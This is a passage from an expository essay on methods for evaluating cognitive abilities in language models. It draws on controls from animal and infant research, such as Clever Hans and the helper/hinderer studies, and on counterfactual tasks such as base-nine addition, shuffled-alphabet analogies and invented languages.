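Real models could somewhat resemble these three because their training texts overlap. Krakauer adds that developers build each model to improve on the last and tune it with known benchmarks in mind. That could raise many benchmark scores together without a matching gain on other tasks.

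### What commonsense benchmarks predict

Kearns's tasks all came from one benchmark and had the same multiple-choice format. Gevers and Daelemans (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, examined whether performance on common-sense benchmarks carries over to less similar tasks that also need unstated everyday knowledge. They tested 23 models from six families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, on Winogrande, HellaSwag and two benchmarks of social and physical knowledge. They also used a revised version of each benchmark, which either left out some of the original items or reworded them.

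The outcomes to predict were results on eight further tasks. In one, the model must work out what a character wrongly believes. In another, called TRIP, it must track physical changes through a story and judge whether the events are plausible. Others involve sarcasm, indirect requests and what a speaker implies.

Models that did well on the benchmarks also tended to do well on the false-belief task and TRIP. Whether benchmark scores correlated with sarcasm scores depended on the scoring method. For the other five tasks, no positive correlation remained significant after correction for the number of comparisons, and for implied meaning several correlations were significantly negative. A model's rank on a benchmark differed from its rank on one of the eight tasks by six places on average, compared with 7.7 for two unrelated rankings of 23 models. Someone who chose a model for one of these tasks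 by its benchmark score would therefore often choose badly.

A benchmark's subject was also a poor guide to which tasks its scores predicted. Overall, benchmarks correlated less with tasks from their own area, such as social reasoning, than with tasks from other areas. Repairing the benchmarks did not make them better predictors either. Winogrande correlated at 0.88 with the false-belief task, but a reworded version correlated at only 0.35.

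Gevers and Daelemans then checked whether commonsense scores help predict accuracy beyond what general capability predicts. When they controlled for model size, family and scores on three unrelated benchmarks, no correlation remained significant, but with 23 models and that many controls, the analysis could easily have missed a real relationship. They also fitted a formula to five model families and used it to predict accuracy in the sixth. For false beliefs, size and the unrelated benchmarks alone gave worse predictions than guessing the average. With commonsense scores added, the best formula explained 48% of the variation in accuracy. For TRIP, adding them raised the variation explained from 4% to 45%.

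Some of the weak results may be due to the tasks. The smallest has 31 questions, so the score of a model with a true accuracy of 50% would have a standard error of 9 points, enough to change the ranking of similar models. The study is better evidence that these benchmarks predict two particular tasks than that they fail to predict the rest. It gives little support to the claim that a high score shows common sense in general.

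### The psychometric definition of AGI

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) relies more heavily on human testing. It defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It measures this with ten broad abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, each worth up to 10 points, so a system that can do all the listed tasks scores 100. DeepMind's Cognitive Framework has no overall total.

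| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The tasks include retelling a story after a delay, finding a route through a maze and judging whether two nonsense words rhyme. There is no fixed set of questions, so evaluators can use the best tests available. Hendrycks and colleagues usually treat passing a particular dataset as necessary but not sufficient for mastering a task. To guard against contamination, they recommend rewording questions or using similar new ones.

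The definition does not need measurement invariance if it is used only as a checklist of things an educated adult can do, because a system can either retell the story or not. But Hendrycks and colleagues also want to find out whether AI systems have the same underlying abilities as people. That requires each task to draw on the same ability in a machine as in a person, which is doubtful for some tasks.

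Speed belongs in a theory of human intelligence partly because people who process information quickly also tend to do better on other tests. But an engineer can make a language model faster by running it on better chips, without changing its answers. Repeating a list of digits strains a person's short-term memory, but a language model still has the list in its input when it produces the answer.

Kearns warns against applying this theory wholesale to language models, because its categories come from how scores vary among people. The failure of Ilić and Gignac's four-ability model is a reason to take the warning seriously, although better tests might have given a different result.

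The definition does correct one fault of ordinary exams, which leave out abilities that every human candidate has. GPT-4 could score 297 on the bar exam without being able to form lasting memories of new experiences, because the examiners had no reason to test for that ability. The definition does test for it, and GPT-4 scores zero. Developers often work around this gap by putting large amounts of text into the model's input. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and argue that they can make a system look more general than it is.

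A total score can hide a missing ability. A system with full marks on nine abilities and zero on memory storage would score 90 out of 100, although Hendrycks and colleagues say it would be functionally impaired by a form of amnesia. They chose to weight the abilities equally, and they recommend reporting the score for each ability alongside the total. In people, abilities are positively correlated, so a psychologist can make a rough guess about one that a test left out. GPT-5 scored the full 10 for mathematics and 0 for memory storage, so such a guess can be badly wrong for a machine.

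## Control experiments with animals and infants

Animals and infants can't explain how they solved a problem, and they may not have used the method an adult would. When one passes a test, psychologists therefore look for a control condition, a version of the experiment in which a rival explanation predicts a different result. A famous example comes from Berlin in 1904.

### Clever Hans

*Clever Hans* (Pfungst, 1911) describes a horse, Hans, that seemed to do arithmetic. His owner, a retired mathematics teacher named von Osten, had taught him for four years, rewarding him with bread and carrots. Hans answered by tapping a forefoot, so for 2/5 + 1/2 he tapped 9 and then 10. He also appeared to read, tell the time and recognise musical notes, and he answered strangers when von Osten was away.

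In September 1904, thirteen men, including a circus manager, a zoo director and the psychologist Carl Stumpf, met to find out whether anyone was deliberately signalling to the horse. They found no tricks and also ruled out unintentional signals "of the kind which are at present familiar". Many people took this to mean that Hans could think, and retellings still present it that way. Stumpf pointed out that the group had not claimed this, and that Hans might be responding to an unfamiliar kind of signal.

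Pfungst, who worked with Stumpf, ran most of the decisive tests that autumn. In one series, von Osten whispered a number in the horse's ear, Pfungst whispered another, and they asked Hans for the sum. Nobody present knew the answer, so Hans should do as well as usual if he could add, but fail if he needed a signal from someone who knew it. He got 3 of 31 sums right. When they repeated each sum after sharing their numbers, he got 29 of 31. With number cards, he was right 8% of the time when nobody else could see the card and 98% when the questioner could.

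Von Osten's own explanation was that Hans could tell when a questioner didn't know the answer and lost respect for him. Pfungst's other main control was to fit Hans with large blinders, so that the horse could hear but not see the questioner beside him. Hans got 2 of 35 answers right. When the questioner stepped forward into view, Hans got 89% right with the blinders still on, so discomfort did not cause his failures.

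Both controls could easily have gone wrong. With an earlier, smaller pair of blinders, Pfungst often couldn't tell whether Hans could see round the edge. Hans answered 72% of those doubtful trials correctly. Von Osten counted them as trials in which the horse could not see, which made it look as if Hans needed no visual signal. In another series, Hans correctly named the weekday for 4 of 14 dates whose weekdays the questioner had not worked out, but the horse's keeper was standing nearby and knew those four. When Pfungst asked about more distant dates, Hans and the keeper both failed.

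Before anyone had identified the signal, these controls showed that Hans needed to see someone who knew the answer. Stumpf had expected the signal to be a faint whisper. Pfungst found it by watching von Osten, who leaned forward slightly after each question to see the hoof and jerked his head up very slightly when the taps reached the right number. Hans started tapping at the first movement and stopped at the second. Hans could respond even when the questioner's back was turned, although some accounts say that he read the questioner's face.

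Pfungst could then make Hans give wrong answers at will. He asked Hans to add 3 and 4, kept his head still until the fourteenth tap, and got the answer 14. This showed that the questioner's head movement was enough to determine Hans's answer, while the earlier controls had shown only that Hans depended on the questioner.

### Helpers and hinderers

Pfungst's result settled the matter for most scientists, but a more recent dispute about infants has been harder to resolve. In 2007 the psychologists Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom had 6- and 10-month-olds watch a puppet show in which a wooden shape with eyes, the climber, tries to get up a hill and fails. In one scene a second shape, the helper, pushes it to the top. In another, a hinderer pushes it back down. When offered the helper and the hinderer, most infants reached for the helper. Infants also preferred the helper to a neutral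 character, and the neutral character to the hinderer.

Hamlin and her colleagues concluded that infants judge others by how they treat a third party, and that this ability is innate. They had controlled for simpler explanations, such as a liking for upward movement. But Scarf, Imuta and colleagues (2012), in *Social Evaluation or Simple Association?*, noticed another difference between the scenes. The climber bounced up and down after reaching the top, but not after the hinderer pushed it down. Infants might like the bouncing and reach for the shape they associate with it.

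Scarf and colleagues tested this on 48 ten-month-olds, 16 in each of three conditions.

| When the climber bounced | Predicted choice if infants judge helpfulness | Predicted choice if infants like bouncing | Infants choosing the helper |
|---|---|---|---|
| After help | Helper | Helper | 12 of 16 |
| After hindrance | Helper | Hinderer | 4 of 16 |
| After both | Helper | No preference | 8 of 16 |

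The first row repeats the original experiment, and both explanations predict its result. The other two rows favour the bouncing explanation. The groups are small, and chance alone would produce a split of at least 12 to 4, in either direction, about 8% of the time. But the first two conditions differ only in when the climber bounced, and chance would produce a difference between them as large as 12 versus 4 only about 1% of the time.

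In a separate experiment without bouncing, 7 of 8 infants preferred a neutral character to the helper. Scarf and colleagues suggest that infants dislike seeing the helper collide with the climber. Parents kept their eyes shut while their child chose, and the experimenter holding the tray did not know which shape was which, so neither could give the kind of signal Hans had used.

Hamlin replied with new experiments in 2015. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell recounts the exchange in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, based on a lecture at NeurIPS 2025. Hamlin argued that small differences in staging, such as where the climber's eyes pointed, may have stopped infants from seeing that the climber was trying to reach the top. An infant who doesn't recognise a goal can't recognise help in reaching it, so infants could fail this version of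 the test even if they prefer helpers. Recognising the goal is an auxiliary demand, meaning something a test requires besides the competence it is meant to measure.

A much larger study, *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* (2024), later failed to find the original effect. Researchers in 37 laboratories on five continents tested 1,018 infants aged 5.5 to 10.5 months and included 567 in the analysis. Only 49.3% preferred the helper. In a control condition where the characters pushed an inanimate object, 55.9% preferred the one that pushed it up. Neither figure differed significantly from 50%. If about half the infants were in each condition, the margin of error is about 6 points, so the study would almost certainly have detected a preference as strong as 75%. In an earlier, smaller replication, *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?* (2020), 16 of 32 infants chose the helper.

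Infants may still prefer helpers in other situations. *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers*, a later study, found this preference using a story about a ball and measuring where infants looked instead of what they reached for. Looking may be a more sensitive measure, and the ball story may produce a larger effect than the hill. The ManyBabies research network acknowledges in *What 5000 babies can tell us about developing minds* that testing more infants would not remove these problems of method. The null result is strong evidence only about whether infants reach for the helper after watching the hill scene. It also means researchers spent years on rival explanations for a preference they had not yet shown to be reliable.

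### Transfer tests and transitive inference

A transfer test gives a trained animal a new problem to find out what it learned from the old ones. Suppose a pigeon learns to peck whichever of two lights matches a sample. It may have learned a general rule, to choose the same colour, or a separate rule for each colour, such as "after red, peck red". Both work for the training colours, but only the general rule works for a colour the pigeon has never seen.

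Researchers usually disagree about whether conceptual or associative learning explains the results of such tests. In the associative explanation, the animal has only linked particular sights or actions with rewards. The disagreement is especially clear for transitive inference, which means concluding from "A is above B" and "B is above C" that "A is above C".

In the standard experiment, an animal is trained on five pictures, A to E, shown in neighbouring pairs. It gets food for choosing A over B, B over C, C over D, and D over E. The experimenter then offers B and D, which the animal has never seen together. This is a better test than offering A and E, because B and D were each the right choice in one pair and the wrong choice in another, whereas choosing A always earned food and choosing E never did. Monkeys, rats, pigeons and crows have all tended to choose B, as an animal that had worked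 out the order would.

But B and D can still have different reward histories. Animals usually learn the end pairs, AB and DE, more easily than the middle ones. Suppose an animal sees each pair 100 times and chooses correctly on 95% of the trials with end pairs and 80% of those with middle pairs (these figures are hypothetical).

- It chooses B correctly 80 times in BC and wrongly 5 times in AB, so 80 of its 85 choices of B earn food, or 94%.
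- It chooses D correctly 95 times in DE and wrongly 20 times in CD, so 95 of its 115 choices of D earn food, or 83%.

An animal that simply prefers the picture with the higher success rate will therefore choose B over D without knowing anything about the order.

The psychologist Thomas Zentall investigated another associative explanation, called value transfer, in which a picture may gain some appeal from appearing beside one that earns food. B could gain more from appearing beside A, which always earned food, than D could from appearing beside C, which earned food in only one of its two pairs. In 1994, Zentall and Lou Sherburne trained pigeons on two separate pairs of lights. Pecking the better light earned food every time in one pair but only half the time in the other, and pecking the worse light never earned food. When the pigeons later had to choose between the two worse lights, they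 preferred the one that had appeared beside the more reliable light. The lights formed no ordered series, so value transfer can produce a preference without any reasoning about order.

An experimenter can rule out reward history as an explanation by making it favour the wrong answer. Greg Jensen and colleagues did this with monkeys in 2019 by varying the size of the rewards, so that choosing by expected reward conflicted with choosing by list position. The monkeys still learned to choose by position. This is good evidence that they learned something about order, but it doesn't show that they reasoned from one pair to the next. They might instead remember roughly where each picture belongs along a line, which would also put B ahead of D.

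### Morgan's canon

If an associative explanation and a conceptual one both fit the results, many psychologists prefer the associative one. They usually cite Morgan's canon, which the British psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan proposed in 1894. Under this rule, researchers should not explain an animal's action by a higher psychological faculty if a lower one would be enough. He later added that the rule does not apply if there is independent evidence that the animal has the higher faculty.

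The philosopher Elliott Sober objects to treating the canon as a general default. It is a mistake to credit an animal with an ability it lacks or to deny it one it has, and Sober sees no general reason to guard only against the first error. An explanation that uses only simple associations may also need a great many of them, so it isn't necessarily simpler overall. For closely related species, there may even be an evolutionary reason to prefer the richer explanation. If humans and chimpanzees behave alike, it may take fewer evolutionary changes for both to have inherited one mechanism than for each to have developed its own. This evolutionary argument doesn't apply to language models, which share no ancestor with us.

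The psychologist Elizabeth Spelke made a similar demand of sceptics about infant cognition, asking anyone who proposed a simpler explanation to provide evidence for it. Scarf and colleagues quote her rule that "No hypothesis should be considered guilty until proven innocent". They provided such evidence in the case of the bouncing climber. But when Hamlin's group later found that eight-month-olds prefer a character who hinders an antisocial puppet to one who helps it, Scarf and colleagues said only that association could explain this too.

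I think Sober and Spelke are right that the simpler explanation also needs testing. In terms of Bayes' rule, Morgan's canon affects only the starting odds, which evidence from a good control can outweigh. Pfungst did not need to appeal to simplicity, because he could make Hans tap 14 for 3 + 4.

### The same controls for language models

In *Baby steps in evaluating the capacities of large language models*, the developmental psychologist Michael Frank proposes studying language models with methods from infant research. He compares studying children to meeting an alien intelligence, because in both cases researchers must find out whether the other mind has concepts like their own. Mitchell adopts this comparison in her principles for evaluating AI. She also cites Rane and colleagues, who apply principles from animal research to language models and use transitive inference as their case study.

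The control for reward history has to change for a language model, because its prompt can contain the whole series: Ada is taller than Ben, Ben is taller than Cal, Cal is taller than Dan, and Dan is taller than Eve. Asking whether Ben or Dan is taller still avoids the two ends of the series, but a model could answer correctly by choosing whichever of the two names came first in the prompt. Shuffling the sentences so that Dan comes before Ben makes that shortcut give the wrong answer. Invented names also help, since the model may have learned facts about real people or objects from its training text.

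Another control changes the relation. If Ada beat Ben at chess, Ben beat Cal, and Cal beat Dan, it doesn't follow that Ben beat Dan, so the right answer is that nobody can tell. A model that had only learned to link names into a chain would still answer Ben.

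## Tests that change the rules of a familiar task

An examiner can make a sum unfamiliar without using longer numbers by changing the base. In base ten, the ordinary system, a column holds the digits 0 to 9 and carries when it reaches ten. In base nine, it holds 0 to 8 and carries when it reaches nine. The sum 27 + 62 then has two answers:

- In base ten, 7 + 2 = 9, so write 9; then 2 + 6 = 8, so write 8. The answer is 89.
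- In base nine, 7 + 2 makes nine, so write 0 and carry 1; then 2 + 6 + 1 makes nine, so write 0 and carry 1. The answer is 100.

The method is the same in both bases, and only the number at which a column carries changes. Someone who understands carrying can adjust to the new rule. A system that has only stored base-ten sums will answer 89, which isn't a valid number in base nine because base nine has no digit 9.

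The examiner has to choose the sums with some care, because some, such as 12 + 34 = 46, have the same answer in base nine and base ten. If the sums were random pairs of two-digit base-nine numbers, a model that ignored the instruction and added in base ten would still get about 24% of them right.

A changed-rule task keeps the reasoning of a familiar task but alters a convention that is common in the model's training data. Researchers often call such tasks counterfactual. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) describes them using a function *f* with an input *x* and background conventions *w*. For addition, *x* is the pair of numbers and *w* is the base, so *f*<sub>10</sub>(27, 62) = 89 and *f*<sub>9</sub>(27, 62) = 100. Most tests of generalization change *x*, but when a model was trained on much of the internet, it is hard to be sure that the new *x* wasn't in its training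 data. Changing *w* avoids much of this problem, because having seen every two-digit sum in base ten doesn't give a model the answers in base nine.

A model might fail such a test only because it has not understood the new rule. Wu and colleagues therefore add a comprehension check, a much easier question that also depends on the rule. For base nine, they ask which number comes after a given number. The number after 18 is 20, so a model that answers 19 is still counting in base ten.

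### Eleven tasks from 2023

Wu and colleagues gave eleven tasks of this kind to four models, of which OpenAI's GPT-4 was generally the strongest. These are some of its results when the prompt asked it to think step by step:

| Task | What changed | Usual rule | Changed rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-digit addition | Base nine | 98% | 39% |
| Working out the result of a Python program | Lists are numbered from 1, not 0 | 74% | 25% |
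| Drawing logical conclusions | Premises contradict common sense | 99% | 83% |
| Giving coordinates for three objects | The compass directions are turned by 180 degrees | 98% | 9% |
| Judging whether a chess opening is legal | Knights and bishops swap starting squares | 88% | 54% |
| Completing a set in the card game SET | The rule for the number on the cards is reversed | 100% | 61% |

GPT-4 passed at least 90% of the comprehension checks for every changed rule in the table, so misunderstanding the rule is unlikely to explain most of these drops. The chess result is worse than it looks because random guessing would score 50%.

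With step-by-step prompting, GPT-4 scored 60% on addition in base eight, 39% in base nine, 57% in base eleven and 74% in base sixteen. It did better in bases eight and sixteen than in nine and eleven, although nine and eleven are closer to ten and base sixteen needs six extra digits, usually written A to F. Programmers often use bases eight and sixteen, so they appear more often in a model's training text. This suggests that GPT-4's skill at addition was partly tied to the bases it had seen most.

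GPT-4's competence was not entirely tied to the usual rules. When Wu and colleagues put worked examples in the prompt, its accuracy in base nine rose to 67% with two examples and 88% with sixteen. They emphasise that this was still below its almost perfect accuracy in base ten. But sixteen examples cover only a tiny fraction of the 5,184 ordered pairs of two-digit numbers in base nine, so GPT-4 must have combined them with some more general method it already had. Wu and colleagues conclude that reasoning and reciting can coexist in one model. They also found that models that did better under the usual rules mostly did better under the changed ones.

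A changed rule can make a task harder as well as less familiar. Musicians asked for the fifth note of a well-known tune in an unusual key may first recall it in the usual key and then transpose it, which adds a step. People would probably also be slower and less accurate at arithmetic in base nine than in base ten. Wu and colleagues conjecture that people could adapt with enough time, but they did not test this.

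A changed rule can also be more familiar to the model than the tester expects. Google's PaLM-2 placed objects correctly 84% of the time on an ordinary map and 95% of the time when north and south were swapped. Some plotting software measures vertical position down from the top of the screen, so PaLM-2's training data may have included many upside-down coordinates.

All these models date from 2023, before developers began training reasoning models to work through problems at length. Asking GPT-4 to write out its steps raised its accuracy in base nine from 23% to 39% but lowered it in base eight from 82% to 60%. The size of the drop in these models is therefore a poor guide to how a current reasoning model would do.

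### The letter-string dispute

A longer argument about changed rules began when Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2022) claimed in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* that GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, could reason by analogy. They tested it on several kinds of problem, including letter strings. For example, if a b c d changes to a b c e, what does i j k l change to? Most people answer i j k m, replacing the last letter with the next one in the alphabet. Harder versions add complications, such as writing the second string backwards or doubling each letter.

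GPT-3 did better than 57 university students on the letter strings overall. Its odds of a correct answer were 1.76 times theirs, so if the students had got 50% right, GPT-3 would have got 64%. It also tended to do worse on the same types of problem as the students, with a correlation of 0.7 between its accuracy and theirs. Webb and colleagues concluded that GPT-3 had acquired a general ability to solve analogies without being trained on them.

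The ordinary alphabet appears all over the internet. *Response* (Hodel and West, 2023) put its letters in a new order and also used steps of two letters instead of one. GPT-3 did worse on these problems. Hodel and West also tested people, but only to confirm that the problems were valid. In their view, the evidence against GPT-3 was that its performance depended on the alphabet.

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Lewis and Mitchell (2024) ran a larger study with GPT-3, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and 263 people. They moved 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters of the alphabet, or replaced the letters with other symbols, and included the new alphabet in the prompt. In one alphabet, b and u are swapped. If a u c d changes to a u c e, then q r s t should change to q r s b, because b now follows t. A model that used the ordinary alphabet would answer q r s u.

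On the simplest problems, people were about equally accurate with every alphabet. The models became less accurate when the alphabet changed, especially with symbols. The table gives average accuracy over all alphabets, including the ordinary one, so it shows the gap between people and models but not how much the models' accuracy dropped.

| Added complications | People | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
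|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.4% | 48.8% | 35.0% | 45.2% |
| One | 35.8% | 33.3% | 17.5% | 27.1% |
| Two | 31.7% | 19.4% | 13.1% | 21.9% |
| Three | 26.0% | 16.0% | 7.8% | 19.5% |

GPT-3 appears to do almost as well as people on problems with one complication, but the human score includes problems with symbol alphabets and GPT-3's score does not. People also did much worse on problems that combined a symbol alphabet with a complication. Mitchell later said in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* that people solve the variants about as well as the originals, which is true of the simplest problems but not of all of them.

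Lewis and Mitchell also repeated the original experiment. GPT-3 scored about as well as before, but their participants, recruited online, did better on the simplest problems than the original students had. GPT-3's original lead over people came mainly from those problems, so that lead may have depended partly on who took the test.

### Counting and code

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, replied that the new problems also test counting. To work with a shuffled alphabet, a model has to find each letter's position in a list. Language models were known to be bad at counting items, so a model could fail even if it understood the analogy.

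They tested this by letting a version of GPT-4 write and run code. In one problem, q a h v changes to q a h m, and the model has to change k w b f in the same way. GPT-4 wrote a short program that found v at position 15 of the shuffled alphabet and m at position 17. It concluded that the last letter moves two places, ran more code to apply this to f, and correctly answered k w b t. Nobody had told it to use code or mentioned that positions mattered.

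With code, GPT-4 solved 40 of 60 problems with steps of one letter and 30 of 60 with steps of two. Its accuracy did not differ significantly from that of 196 people, but it did significantly worse than them without code. The comparison is fairly rough, since the margin of error on 40 out of 60 is about 12 percentage points either way.

Some of the wrong answers followed a reasonable rule. For example, when x k l y w changes to x y l k w, the intended rule is to sort the letters into the order of the shuffled alphabet. But swapping the second and fourth letters gives the same result. For h r q a j, sorting gives j r q a h and swapping gives h a q r j. Alternative rules like this explained 23 of GPT-4's 50 errors (46%), compared with 39% of people's errors in Lewis and Mitchell's data.

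GPT-4 might have seen Hodel and West's problems, because its training data extended past their publication. To check, Webb and colleagues made up another alphabet, and GPT-4 with code did about as well on problems that used it.

However, the experiment doesn't isolate counting, because the two versions of GPT-4 also had different prompts. The version without code was told to give only the answer, while the version with code could write out its reasoning at length, and usually did. Some or all of the improvement could have come from the written reasoning. A third version that could write out its reasoning but not use code would have helped separate the two explanations.

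GPT-4's worst results with code are also ambiguous. It got 9 of 10 problems wrong when it had to extend a sequence by a step of two letters. In these cases, it assumed the step was one instead of using code to measure the step in the example. Webb and colleagues treat this as further evidence that GPT-4 has trouble counting. But noticing how the example changes is part of solving an analogy, so GPT-4 may have missed the rule.

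Lewis and Mitchell also checked whether the models could name the letter before or after a given one in each new alphabet, and the models usually could. This makes it less likely that finding positions was the whole difficulty, but doesn't rule it out. A model that gets each such step right 95% of the time will get all the steps in a four-step problem right only 81% of the time.

Another of Lewis and Mitchell's experiments is harder to explain by counting. Webb and colleagues' original study included digit matrices, three-by-three grids of numbers in which the solver has to work out the pattern and fill in the blank last cell. Lewis and Mitchell moved the blank to a random cell in one variant and replaced the digits with symbols in another.

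| | Original | Blank moved | Symbols for digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 71.5% | 77.1% | 70.4% |
| GPT-3.5 | 81.3% | 48.0% | 79.0% |
| GPT-4 | 81.0% | 47.7% | 79.2% |

Both models did better than people on the original problems and much worse when the blank moved. GPT-4 could still identify the position of the blank in 9 out of 9 simple checks, while GPT-3.5 managed 6 out of 9. Replacing the digits made little difference, so unfamiliar symbols alone do not explain the failures on letter strings. (Problems that depend on counting up or down were left out of the symbol variant because the symbols have no order.)

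Moving the blank may reduce a language model's accuracy even if the model has found the pattern. A language model produces text by continuing it, and in the original format the answer comes at the end of the grid, where the model would continue anyway. When the blank is in the middle, the model has to go back and fill a gap.

### Auxiliary demands

Counting letters and filling a gap are possible auxiliary demands, as recognising the climber's goal may have been for the infants. Millière and Rathkopf (2026) discuss the letter-string dispute as an example in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*. They count a requirement as an auxiliary demand only if it lowers performance and is conceptually independent of the competence being tested. Counting seems to meet the second condition, since someone could understand "replace the last letter with the next one" but lose their place in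 a shuffled alphabet. People rarely lose their place when they are looking at the printed alphabet, so the same test can be harder for a model for reasons that have little to do with analogy.

This changes how much evidence a failure gives against a general method. In the earlier Bayesian example, a general method had a 0.85 chance of passing the variant, and a failure lowered the probability that the model had a general method to 0.16. If the need to count cuts that chance of passing to 0.4, the same failure lowers the probability only to about 0.43.

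Auxiliary demands can come from the way an examiner asks a question. Millière and Rathkopf describe a study by Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank, who compared two ways of testing whether models distinguish a grammatical sentence, such as "every child has studied", from an ungrammatical one, such as "every child have studied". One was to show a model both sentences and ask it to reply with the number of the better one. The other was to measure which sentence the model assigned a higher probability. Models often did better on the second test, which doesn't require them to make an explicit judgement about grammar.

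A model may also fail because it can't do enough computation before answering. Requiring an immediate answer is like making a student do a long calculation in their head. Millière and Rathkopf treat this separately from auxiliary demands because it limits work on the main task instead of adding another task. They tested an experimental model that can repeat an internal computation before it answers. In one test sentence, someone needed larger jars for glow sticks because something was too big, and the model had to identify what. It favored "jars" after a few repetitions and the correct answer, "glow sticks", after more.

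Webb and colleagues changed two things at once. They let GPT-4 run code, which removed the need to count, and let it explain its answers, which gave it more room to work. Either trouble with counting or too little room to work could make a model fail the test even if it understands the analogy. The two explanations predict different results for a model that can write out its reasoning but can't run code.

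Researchers could blame almost any failure on some extra demand, so that explanation is only useful if they test it. They can remove the suspected demand while keeping the rest of the task, or add it to a task the model already does well and see whether accuracy falls. In letter-string problems, for example, they could print each letter's position beside it in the shuffled alphabet. The model would still have to find the rule but would no longer have to count through the alphabet. If its accuracy didn't improve, counting would be a less convincing explanation for its failures.

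Which demands are auxiliary also depends on what someone wants to know. A psychologist studying analogy can reasonably disregard errors caused by poor counting, but a company that wants a model to process ordered lists can't, because a wrong answer does the same harm whatever caused it.

### Matched conditions for people and models

Comparisons between models and people can mislead if the two receive different help. Millière and Rathkopf cite a study by Yair Lakretz and colleagues, which found that people handled difficult nested sentences better than language models did. In "The dogs that the boy whom the teachers like feeds are hungry", for example, the reader has to match "are" with "dogs", "feeds" with "boy" and "like" with "teachers". But the people had received instructions, practice and feedback, while the models were given no examples.

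Andrew Lampinen repeated the test with a few examples in the models' prompts to make up for the difference. The models then did as well as people or better, even on sentences with more layers than the human participants had been given, so the original comparison had underestimated the models.

The same objection applies in part to the letter-string studies. Lewis and Mitchell gave each person a simple practice problem and then showed them its solution, but they gave the models no worked example. A single example can greatly raise or lower a model's accuracy. In Wu and colleagues' experiment, one worked sum raised GPT-4's accuracy from 39% to 48% in base nine but lowered it from 57% to 26% in base eleven. However, Lewis and Mitchell did try several prompts on the models and used the one that produced the best results.

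Lewis and Mitchell gave no examples because they were testing the claim that GPT-3 could solve new problems without direct training. With examples, they would have been testing a different claim. But if people need a practice problem to understand what the examiner wants, the comparison is fair only if both the people and the models get one, or neither does.

Researchers can also expect too much of people. *A suite of LMs comprehend puzzle statements* (2026) re-examines a claim that language models lag behind people in understanding simple statements, and argues that the earlier work overestimated people and underestimated models. Both people and the weaker models had particular trouble with questions that invite a reasonable inference beyond the literal wording. Someone who draws such an inference may have understood the statement even if their answer is marked wrong. Llama-2-70B, an older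 model, came close to the maximum accuracy when the reanalysis measured the probabilities the model gave to the possible answers.

A human comparison group can reveal problems with the test as well as with the models. If people also do worse on a variant, the variant is harder, and a drop in the models' scores is less surprising. Lewis and Mitchell's most informative results are therefore those for the simplest letter strings and the moved blank, where people's scores did not drop.

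### Invented languages

Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, took the idea of changed rules further by inventing languages. The phrase "stochastic parrots" comes from Emily Bender and colleagues (2021). Zimmerman and colleagues wanted to test the strong view that superficial patterns, such as which words tend to occur together, can explain everything a language model does. They described rules that conflict with such patterns and gave the models no examples of correct output. They also tried to avoid rules that depend on counting or mathematics.

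The models tested were GPT-4o, OLMo, Llama and Qwen3. Qwen3 was tested with and without its "thinking" mode, in which it reasons at length before answering. Each version produced 50 outputs per rule.

One set of rules used pairs of letters that are rare in English. The control prompt listed these pairs but asked for an ordinary English story. The other prompt described them as the building blocks of a new language and asked for a story in that language. If the models were only echoing unusual letters from their prompts, the two prompts should have given similar results. For GPT-4o, the rare pairs made up a median of 0.2% of all letter pairs with the control prompt and 57% with the new-language prompt. Llama, which had been trained only to continue text, showed no reliable difference between the two.

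Another rule required the models to add an irrelevant second verb wherever they used a verb and to mark it with the ending -qw. When a second version of the prompt also required the extra verb to be unrelated in meaning to the original verb, every model chose less similar pairs. To do this, a model has to act on a relation between meanings and depart from ordinary English, where nearby verbs tend to be related.

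The hardest rules involved translating from one invented language to another. In one task, the ending -qw marks the past tense in the first language but the future in the second, which uses -jx for the past, so copying the ending would change the meaning. This task had about 15 such requirements. A second translation task had about 17, and its correct answers used numbers and punctuation that did not appear in the prompt.

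Zimmerman and colleagues set a low bar for success. They count a result in the models' favour if the output moves in the direction that the rule predicts, even if it breaks the rule in many places. A translation meets this standard if it is closer to the correct answer than random strings of characters are. A model could pass that test on the first translation task partly by reusing words and endings from the prompt. The second task prevents this, and OLMo and Llama did no better on it than random strings made from the relevant characters.

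This standard suits their purpose because they only need some behaviour that superficial patterns can't explain. Qwen3 with thinking sometimes produced a translation that matched the answer exactly, which is hard to explain as imitation of familiar text. These results count against the strong view of language models as parrots, but a few exact matches don't show that a model follows new rules reliably or that its competence is general.

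On the second translation task, Qwen3 with thinking had a median similarity to the correct answer of 0.65, where 1 is a perfect match. No other model, including Qwen3 without thinking, scored above GPT-4o's 0.06. Letting the same model reason at length made a large difference, which supports the suspicion that having room to work through a problem explains some of the improvement in Webb and colleagues' experiment with code.

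It's less clear whether reasoning models still do worse when the rules become less familiar. Zimmerman and colleagues write that performance fell substantially for every model between the first translation task and the second. But their combined score, which averages exact matches with closeness to the answer, gives a different picture for Qwen3 with thinking:

| Model | First translation task | Second translation task |
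|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.29 | 0.14 |
| Qwen3 without thinking | 0.32 | 0.18 |
| Qwen3 with thinking | 0.38 | 0.37 |

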